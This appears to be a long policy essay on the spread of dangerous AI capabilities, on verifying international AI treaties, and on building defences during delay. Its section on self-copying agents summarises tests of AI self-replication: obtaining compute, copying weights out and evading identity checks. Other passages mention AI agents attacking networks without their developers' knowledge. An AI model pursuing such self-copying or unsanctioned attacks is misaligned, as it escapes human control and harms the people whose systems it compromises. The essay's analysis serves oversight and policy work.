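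Nobody has published a good measure of how much distillation contributes. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about the September disclosures. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought distillation from Claude clearly explained part of Kimi K3's gains but nowhere near all of them, because many came from the model's great size. The accusing companies and government also have commercial and political reasons to emphasise copying, so the agencies' stronger claim deserves some caution.

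Developers can slow distillation by looking for groups of accounts that behave alike and by warning one another, and the major American companies agreed in 2026 to cooperate on this. But a rival can also buy records of conversations that other customers held through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Filters that stop a model from giving detailed help with an attack may do more to contain the most dangerous skills, because the records then contain no such help to learn from. A model trained on the records can still develop those skills from the general abilities it has copied, and Anthropic thinks such a model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

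### Theft of weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the complete model at once, including abilities that the company's filters block, which makes theft more dangerous than distillation. Theft could cut the lag to a few days, or make it negative if someone steals the model before its release.

The best-documented losses are leaks by people who were trusted with a copy. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. A government that stole a leading model, however, would probably keep it secret. That would add one powerful holder rather than millions of weaker ones, and the victim might never find out about the theft.

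In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing staff and breaking into buildings. They recommended keeping the weights on fewer machines, giving fewer people access to them and making them harder to move off the network. They thought protecting weights from the most capable states would take much more investment. A company that sells access to its models also has to put them on many servers, which limits how tightly it can secure them.

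### How fast costs fall

Falling costs spread dangerous capabilities more slowly than theft does, but no developer can stop costs from falling. Running a model of a given capability gets cheaper every year, and so does training a new one to that level. Estimates of how fast these costs fall vary widely.

In March 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching a fixed benchmark score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. For GPT-4's score on a set of advanced science questions, it had fallen 40-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), found that the cost of running a whole benchmark had fallen 5-fold to 10-fold a year. According to Mozilla figures reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, the price of performance comparable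 to GPT-4's fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. That is a 50-fold fall in total, or about 3.7-fold a year, which is slower than in either study.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months as methods improve (plausible range 5 to 14 months). The last column below shows how long a $1 million cost would take to fall to $1,000 at each rate.

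| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Fall per year | From $1 million to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Tokens, at GPT-4's score on science questions | 40-fold | 1.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run, at a fixed score | 5-fold to 10-fold | 3 to 4.3 years |
| Mozilla, in Business Standard | Tokens, at about GPT-4's level | 3.7-fold | 5.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, from better methods alone | 2.8-fold | 6.6 years |

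The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so the cost of a task falls more slowly than the price per token. Prices also include profit, which shrinks when several companies sell the same open-weight model. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, and estimated that better methods account for an improvement of about 3-fold a year. This figure is for the cost of running models, but it is close to the estimate for training them.

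Two models in Epoch AI's data give a rough check on the training estimate. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train in 2023. Twenty-one months later, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher with 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many. At that rate, the calculations needed fell nearly 3-fold a year. American agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models for V3 as well as R1. If so, some of the saving came from work its competitors had paid for.

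A small group may benefit less than these averages suggest. In a second paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale, and that progress for small models was much slower than people assumed. Someone with a modest budget would usually do better to download a model than to train one.

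### Copies still need hardware

A copied model needs chips to run on, and the most capable models need many, whereas a bacterium builds its copies out of ordinary nutrients. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running it requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The usual estimate that open-weight models are about four months behind therefore applies to people who can use a data centre, and the lag is longer for someone with a single chip.

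Many people can rent the hardware, though. At an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, eight chips would cost $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month. Occasional users can pay a hosting company for each job. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* gives an average of $0.95 per task for Kimi K3 in July 2026. The need for hardware therefore does little to stop a determined group from using a model. It does more to hinder secret or large-scale use, because hosting companies can keep records and turn customers away, and governments can try to control the chips.

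### Agents that copy themselves

An AI agent, a program that uses a model to pursue a goal over many steps, might copy itself without a person's help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of the separate skills this would take. Success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. AISI cautions that success in simplified tests doesn't mean a model could copy itself under real conditions.

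The tests in AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) cover getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a computer, starting the copy somewhere else, and keeping it running. The models tested could rent computers and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble passing the identity checks that banks and hosting companies use and setting up copies that would survive for long.

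Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had reported more dramatic results in December 2024. Agents built on two open-weight models made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. But the weights were already on the machine, which had enough hardware to run a second copy, so the agents did not have to break in anywhere or pay for anything. It is fairly realistic to assume that an agent has the weights of an open-weight model, since it can download them like anyone else, but not that it has free hardware.

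An agent can also do well on separate skills but often fail at the whole job. If a job had six steps and the agent had a 60 per cent chance of success at each, it would finish about 5 per cent of the time. With three independent attempts at every step, it would finish 67 per cent of the time. However, each failed identity check or attempt to break into a computer gives people another chance to notice the agent.

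After that it would have to pay for its own computing. Suppose an agent spends the $29,000 a month from the earlier example on chips and earns $40,000. It would need nearly three months to save the first month's rent for a second set of chips. The number of running copies could grow only as fast as the agent acquired hardware, however quickly it copied its files. But one set of chips can serve many conversations at once, so even a single copy could direct a fair number of agents.

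An agent that stole computing power would not have to rent it. In its one complete run of The Last Ones, Kimi K3 took over a small, weakly defended network with no active defenders. An agent that broke into a real network of about 20 office machines could steal data or money, but it would be very unlikely to find the eight GB300 chips it would need to run another Kimi K3. For those, it would have to break into a data centre and use expensive chips without the owner noticing the missing capacity. If an agent's model stays on its developer's servers, as with the OpenAI models that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the developer can stop the agent by shutting off the model.

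These obstacles shrink as smaller models improve. Inkling-Small, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, fits on a single high-end chip, according to Tom's Hardware. Many more organisations own one such chip than own eight, and an unauthorised copy running on one chip would be much harder to find than one running on eight.

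## What an agreement on dangerous AI could verify

A copied AI model still needs chips to run, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement track chips because nobody can count copies of a model's weights. Inspectors could learn a good deal about large training runs this way, but much less about what people do with models that anyone can download.

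### What carries over from the weapons treaties

A treaty could forbid anyone to develop or use an AI model for mass killing. Such a ban by purpose would work as law, and it would cover models that nobody has invented yet, as the general purpose criterion covers new poisons. But it would not give inspectors a test, because a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in a power station's software for an attacker. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Researchers have no comparable way to examine a model and show what harm it will do.

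*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft treaty presumes that any unauthorised development above certain size limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would then have to establish only how large a training run was.

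Limits on the size of training runs go out of date, as lists of chemicals do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability while staying under the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering a limit whenever a model matches an earlier one on a broad set of tests with less computing power. Regulators would have to act much faster than the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, who took 22 years to make their first change to its schedules.

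| Treaty part | What carries over to AI | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban by purpose** | The law can forbid hostile uses of any model | Inspectors cannot read a purpose from weights |
| **Lists** | Limits on training size, lists of approved methods | Both age as methods improve |
| **Declarations** | Owners can report large clusters and training runs | Users of downloaded models are too numerous to report |
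| **Material accountancy** | Inspectors can count chips and the hours they run | Copying a file leaves no gap in the accounts |
| **Routine inspections** | Inspectors can visit data centres and check serial numbers | Looking at a chip does not show what it is running |
| **Challenge inspections** | A large data centre is hard to move | Its files can leave before inspectors arrive |
| **Supply controls** | Few companies make advanced chips | Weights and methods cross borders easily |
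| **Destruction** | Inspectors can watch someone destroy a chip | Nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone |

Challenge inspections would also risk exposing secrets, a concern that has helped keep the chemical treaty's version from being used. A data centre may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' records and military work unrelated to the suspected violation.

### From the factory to the training run

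*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check that neither was secretly training a very large model. The first task is to find the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removed any. Chip factories would report new production so that each chip was recorded before anyone could hide it.

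Future chips might also prove their location. A server at a known place would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the reply must come from no more than 1,500 km away. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to answer from elsewhere.

Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. A party to the agreement can cheat by dividing a training run among many ordinary-looking buildings, but all of those buildings need chips from a small number of manufacturers.

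Owners would then declare their clusters, and inspectors would rule out those too small to matter. The size cutoff is hard to set because a few clusters of 5,000 chips at different sites might together do the same training as one large cluster.

Next, inspectors have to check what the declared chips are running. One method is "compute accounting", which is similar to the bookkeeping at a plutonium plant. The owner records every job. Inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both countries trust and check whether the results match. They then add up the time they have verified and work out whether the unverified time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

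Accounting for how chips are used is much better at catching enormous training runs than moderate ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² calculations. If an agreement set the limit at 10²⁴, a run of that size would therefore take about 270,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so the run would use only 1.2 per cent of them, and inspectors would have to account for nearly 99 per cent of the cluster's time to rule it out. If the limit were 10²⁶, the run would need about 27 million chip-hours, more than the whole cluster could supply in that period.

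Inspectors could avoid some of this work by limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to anything outside it. The group could still serve customers, but it could not contribute efficiently to a larger training run. The slow connection would also make it harder to steal a model's weights.

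Finally, inspectors must look for chips that nobody declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, include scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres in this search. They propose six layers of verification for rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months:

- security features inside the chips, which keep records of their activity
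- taps on the cables between chips
- external sensors, such as power meters
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. If each had a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation, and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it less than once in a thousand times. But a small, loyal team might evade the whistleblower channel, the interviews and the intelligence agencies together, and one flaw in the chips might compromise all the technical layers. If the six layers amounted to only two independent checks, they would miss the violation 9 per cent of the time.

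### Which tools exist

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) graded 20 proposed hardware controls by how close they were to use and found that the controls a treaty would need most are the least developed. The table sorts the main tools for each step, using these grades and the proposals by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart.

| Step | Usable now | Partly developed | Proposed |
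|---|---|---|---|
| **Find the chips** | Site visits, serial numbers, cameras | — | Chips that securely prove their location |
| **Declare clusters** | Cloud companies' billing records | Identity checks on customers | An international chip register |
| **Check what they run** | Power meters, for rough estimates | Software that recognises AI training | Secure meters in chips, cable taps, jointly trusted data centres |
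| **Find undeclared chips** | Intelligence, interviews, whistleblowers | Power and heat monitoring that can identify AI work | Reliable lie detection |

The partly developed tools mostly work when the owner cooperates. Software has used signs such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work. Even with honest owners, an error rate of 5 per cent would produce 500 false alarms among 10,000 legitimate jobs.

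H100 chips already count their own calculations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. A government that ordered the work today might therefore wait five and a half to eight years. He argues that the meters may only need to show when someone has tampered with them, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

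More access can make up for missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data centre at any time do not need its chips to report their location. Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, but only with great political will. They say most of the methods they describe need years of research first.

### Chip export controls

The United States already restricts access to advanced chips without a treaty. In October 2022 it limited exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The restrictions also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing the finest circuits.

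Advanced chips suit supply controls better than fermenters do, because few companies make them and they have no easy substitute. But Ansari notes that once a chip is sold, the controls themselves provide no way to verify who is using it or for what, or to detect that a buyer in a third country has passed it on. A restricted company can also rent time on chips abroad, so it may not need to smuggle any.

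On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to close the rental route. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. The same week, President Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced.

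Smuggling is a serious objection to any plan that depends on counting chips, because losing even a small share of them can undermine it. Suppose that 1 per cent of a million H100s disappear. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, those 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ calculations in a little over a day, though 10²⁶ would take nearly four months. Scher and colleagues also argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's supply.

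The best reply is that taking a chip, unlike copying a file, removes the original. If every chip were registered and inspectors visited regularly, they would notice that 10,000 were gone, even if they could not find them. Export controls provide no such check, and they give China a reason to make more of its own chips, which an American register would not cover.

An agreement could offer China access to more American chips in exchange for joining a register. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used its chips, it might replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules on use. Chip companies would also gain customers. But the United States would have to trust verification tools that do not yet work well against a determined state.

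### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft of a strict international agreement. The institute, a Californian group, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would run the inspections.

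The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need permission, and smaller ones do not. A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download, took about three times the permitted maximum to train. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025, and they accept that nobody could stop people from using those with public weights. The agreement would therefore do little about dangerous abilities that have already spread, and is meant to prevent new ones.

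Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Governments would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction.

A legal cluster of 16 H100s would need nearly two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such clusters could reach it in about a week if they worked together perfectly, so the draft also forbids owners from combining small clusters for that purpose. Inspectors could not visit every small cluster, so enforcement would depend largely on sales records and intelligence.

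For a run that needs permission, the developer would hand over all the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The draft reverses the approach of the chemical schedules by forbidding a new method until the technical body allows it. This should catch novel techniques sooner, but it would also delay many harmless ones.

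The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but makes them easier to block. The draft's Executive Council approves inspections by consensus, so it appears that either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites, which no single country can do under the chemical treaty. Giving both a veto may be necessary to get them to join. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence as well.

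Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is currently willing to sign such an agreement, and they propose smaller steps towards it. They also accept that a state could abuse its powers to track chips and researchers, though they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

### Restricting research

A limit on chips loses its effect if researchers keep learning to do more with fewer chips. If the calculations needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in just over four years 10²² calculations would achieve what 10²⁴ achieve today, and a developer could run them without asking anyone's permission. A single discovery can also produce a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the calculations needed by an estimated factor of seven.

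The draft therefore restricts research on more capable general AI and research that would make verification harder. It still allows work on narrower systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say that limiting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits on chips meaningful.

Research is much harder to observe than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

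Large experiments are easier to detect, and some are unavoidable, because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. Also, relatively few people can do the work, tens of thousands by Scher's rough estimate.

He lists 28 ways to check on them. Some are already used in other fields. American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could similarly work inside AI companies. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, and offer asylum to their families. Other ideas are new. An AI program could read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it contained forbidden research, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that the program saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

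Scher expects a legal ban to cut the effort devoted to frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to a tenth would stretch those four years to about 42. That assumption is optimistic, since the remaining researchers might be the most determined, and one good idea could undo decades of delay. AI systems may also take over much of the research. They are easier to hide than people, although monitoring them closely would raise fewer privacy objections.

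### Can inspectors see enough without seeing too much?

The working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and lists the impossibility of verification as one reason to expect cooperation on AI to fail. The argument is strong if an agreement is meant to cover every dangerous model, because inspectors can detect almost nothing when someone runs a downloaded model at home.

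An agreement on very large projects would be easier to verify, because they need thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and many employees, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues distinguish between verifying that a training run stayed below a limit and knowing whether the limit keeps anyone safe. Inspectors may be able to do the first while scientists remain unsure about the second, which better inspection would not settle.

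Secrecy is the harder problem, and it involves the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described for weapons inspections. Baker and colleagues propose reducing it with secure devices that examine code and data and report only whether the owner followed the rules. The draft treaty calls for more disclosure. Its technical body could ask for copies of a model during and after training, and would share information about declared runs with both the United States and China. The draft forbids inspectors to take storage devices out of the building, but a company might still fear that they would remember what they read, or that someone would steal the copies.

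Confidential verification methods could make a deal possible where open access could not, but nobody has finished building them. The parties to a treaty signed soon would therefore have to accept either more exposure of their secrets or less certainty that others are complying.

### Sudden jumps and threats of sabotage

Governments would keep all their chips during a pause in training. If a country with 100,000 H100s in monitored data centres expelled the inspectors, it could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in under three hours and reach 10²⁶ in about 11 days, at the rate Scher and colleagues assume. That is only a little longer than a well-prepared state would need to turn plutonium metal into weapon components. Real clusters lose some speed as they grow, but other governments would still have little time to respond.

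The jump could be larger after a long pause. If factories kept making chips during the pause and the world's stock doubled every year, developers would have 32 times as much computing power after five years. Without a pause, they would have used that power gradually, and people could have learned from each new model's failures. When the pause ended or collapsed, developers might make several generations of improvement at once.

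Scher and colleagues recognise the danger of a quick breakout. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the warning time to a decade or more, but people would lose their current AI services. Their draft agreement keeps the chips and relies on inspection and the threat of enforcement. A middle course would be to limit chip production or replace general-purpose chips with ones that can run models but not train them. Engineers would first have to develop such chips.

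In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that countries deter each other from building AI that would let one dominate the rest. If a country tried, its rivals would disable the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They thought great powers were already in this situation, because data centres are large and vulnerable and no rival could safely let another country win.

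MAIM is attractive in practice because it requires no treaty or trust. It could also encourage inspection, because a government that expects to be attacked if its rivals suspect it of building dangerous AI has a reason to show them that it isn't.

Critics, including Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an unmistakable attack. Sabotage has to come before the feared system exists, based on intelligence about a project that may look like ordinary commercial research. There is no obvious point at which a large training run becomes a bid for dominance. A government may attack too early and start a war over a system that posed little threat, or wait for certainty and act too late.

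Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere or the knowledge of the staff. A country that expected attacks on its data centres would have good reason to scatter, bury or hide its chips, as Iraq hid its nuclear work better after Israel bombed its reactor.

That would undermine verification, which works best when chips are in a few known places. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated partly so that other countries could disable them if the agreement broke down. But a government that gives its rivals a complete list of its chips also shows them what to attack. It might accept this if it thought they would attack only after a clear violation, so the threat of attack is more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one.

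### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but not to limit anything that inspectors could measure. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts both governments published after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. The governments set up a regular dialogue on the benefits and risks of AI (which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence") and promised a direct channel for reporting incidents.

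Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the two leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act alone in major operations. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

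Neither government has described a way to check the military promise. An inspector examining a weapon could not easily tell whether an officer would consider its advice or approve it automatically. An incident channel is easier to put into practice, and it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an AI agent attacked foreign computers without its developer's knowledge. But it works only if governments are willing to report their own failures.

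The two leaders also disagree about rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, but he also promotes open-source AI, and publishing a model's weights makes dangerous abilities harder to contain. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the dispute over chip exports is unresolved and that the two expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

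The planned exchange on testing could become a modest start on verification. American and Chinese engineers could hold a trial inspection at one data centre in each country, like the trials held at chemical plants before the Chemical Weapons Convention. They could use old models and no secret data, and see whether they can agree on what each centre's chips have been running.

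## Using delay to build defences when prevention leaks

If a dangerous capability is likely to spread despite inspections and supply controls, governments have two main options. They can tighten prevention until hardly anyone could misuse the capability, or they can use whatever delay prevention gives them to build defences that reduce the harm. The first option would require far more control over ordinary people than any weapons treaty has attempted. The second works only if the defences are ready in time.

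### The case for near-complete prevention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for the first option in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial inventions) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

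Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even crimes that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

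His main example is a history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose he had found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. He could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had closed physics departments, the banned students would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Police could have confiscated batteries and glass, but people would have hidden some, and no modern society can do without metal. Sooner or later people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

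A weapon that copies itself could threaten civilisation even if it were harder to make than one that doesn't. Bostrom imagines a small nuclear bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and thinks most cities might survive in such a world. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

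He considers gentler measures but finds none sufficient in general. Secrecy fails when other people rediscover the idea, supply controls fail when the ingredients are everywhere, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. He estimates that even halving the number of such people would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one attacker or many thousands to devastate civilisation. Halving a population lowers it by log10(2), or about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the number of attackers needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six orders of magnitude, the risk falls by between 0.3/3 and 0.3/6, which gives his 10 and 5 per cent.

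Bostrom thinks two capacities together would protect against most black balls. The first is preventive policing that can intercept almost anyone who starts preparing mass destruction. In an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. The second is global governance strong enough to make every state take part, since a pandemic could start in the one country that refused. A global authority would also have to stop governments from using such weapons when they would gain by striking first.

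He doubts that governments could safely wait for a clear warning. Someone might publish an easy method of mass destruction and leave the police only hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system takes years to build. Governments might therefore need to build the system in advance and keep it on standby.

### Abuse, errors and consent

Bostrom accepts that even a standby system would be dangerous. A despot could use it to crush a rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs. A world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to replace it. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system can operate, but he does not claim that this would work in practice. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He gives a reason for more surveillance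 and stronger global governance, but leaves open whether it outweighs the objections.

Errors would be a serious problem even if everyone running the system were honest. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the penalty. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If the system flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every real plotter. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Even staying within that limit would require a false-alarm rate of no more than one in 10,000.

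The system would also miss some people. If all 8,000 tried, and the police had a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each one, there would be a 55 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Civilisation could survive the loss of a city, but one release of a contagious pathogen might be enough to devastate it. To keep the risk of any attempt succeeding to 1 per cent, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000.

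Governments would also have to consent. Bostrom points out that the superpowers lived with the danger of nuclear war for decades without removing it, which he takes as a reason not to count on a last-minute agreement. The same history is an equally good reason to doubt that governments would agree early. The United States rejected even short visits to vaccine plants, so it is very unlikely to accept cameras worn around its citizens' necks. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to a draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

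Bostrom also makes a more modest proposal, which he calls differential technological development. Funders and researchers would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. This could work even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order of invention would still matter.

### Adaptation buffers

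Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), applies similar reasoning to AI. She distinguishes controls on the most advanced models from controls on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Few companies can build the most advanced models, so governments have some hope of tracking them. But a model with a fixed ability keeps getting cheaper to build. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

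Toner proposes building defences during the adaptation buffer, the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. By then, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers can give defenders more time by delaying wide release, and researchers can do so by forecasting the capability before it appears. She supports temporary limits to gain this time, but thinks that trying to contain a capability permanently would be ineffective and oppressive.

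It can be hard to tell when a buffer has begun. In 2025 Toner thought one had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this. A laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit for novices, but a government that waits for conclusive laboratory evidence may use up the whole buffer.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most AI policy aims to control development and spread. Adaptation means taking both as given and trying to avoid harmful uses, defend against the initial harm or remedy the damage.

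Suppose a criminal uses AI to write personalised emails that trick a company's staff into giving away their passwords. The company can avoid some attempts by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and letting very few people open its most sensitive files. It can limit the damage from a theft by keeping false documents among the real ones.

The table shows how the framework applies to two larger threats. The cyber examples come from Bernardi and colleagues. Most of the biological ones come from Toner, who says she is no expert in the subject.

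| | Cyber attack on essential services | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoid** | Agreements between countries to trace and prosecute attackers | Screening of DNA orders |
| **Defend** | AI tools that find and patch flaws | Disease monitoring, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air |
| **Remedy** | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Treatments and vaccines that factories can produce quickly |

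A society can list the defences it needs and still not build them. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers. With AI, governments may have to identify a threat, choose a response and put it in place within months.

### Which defences fit into four months?

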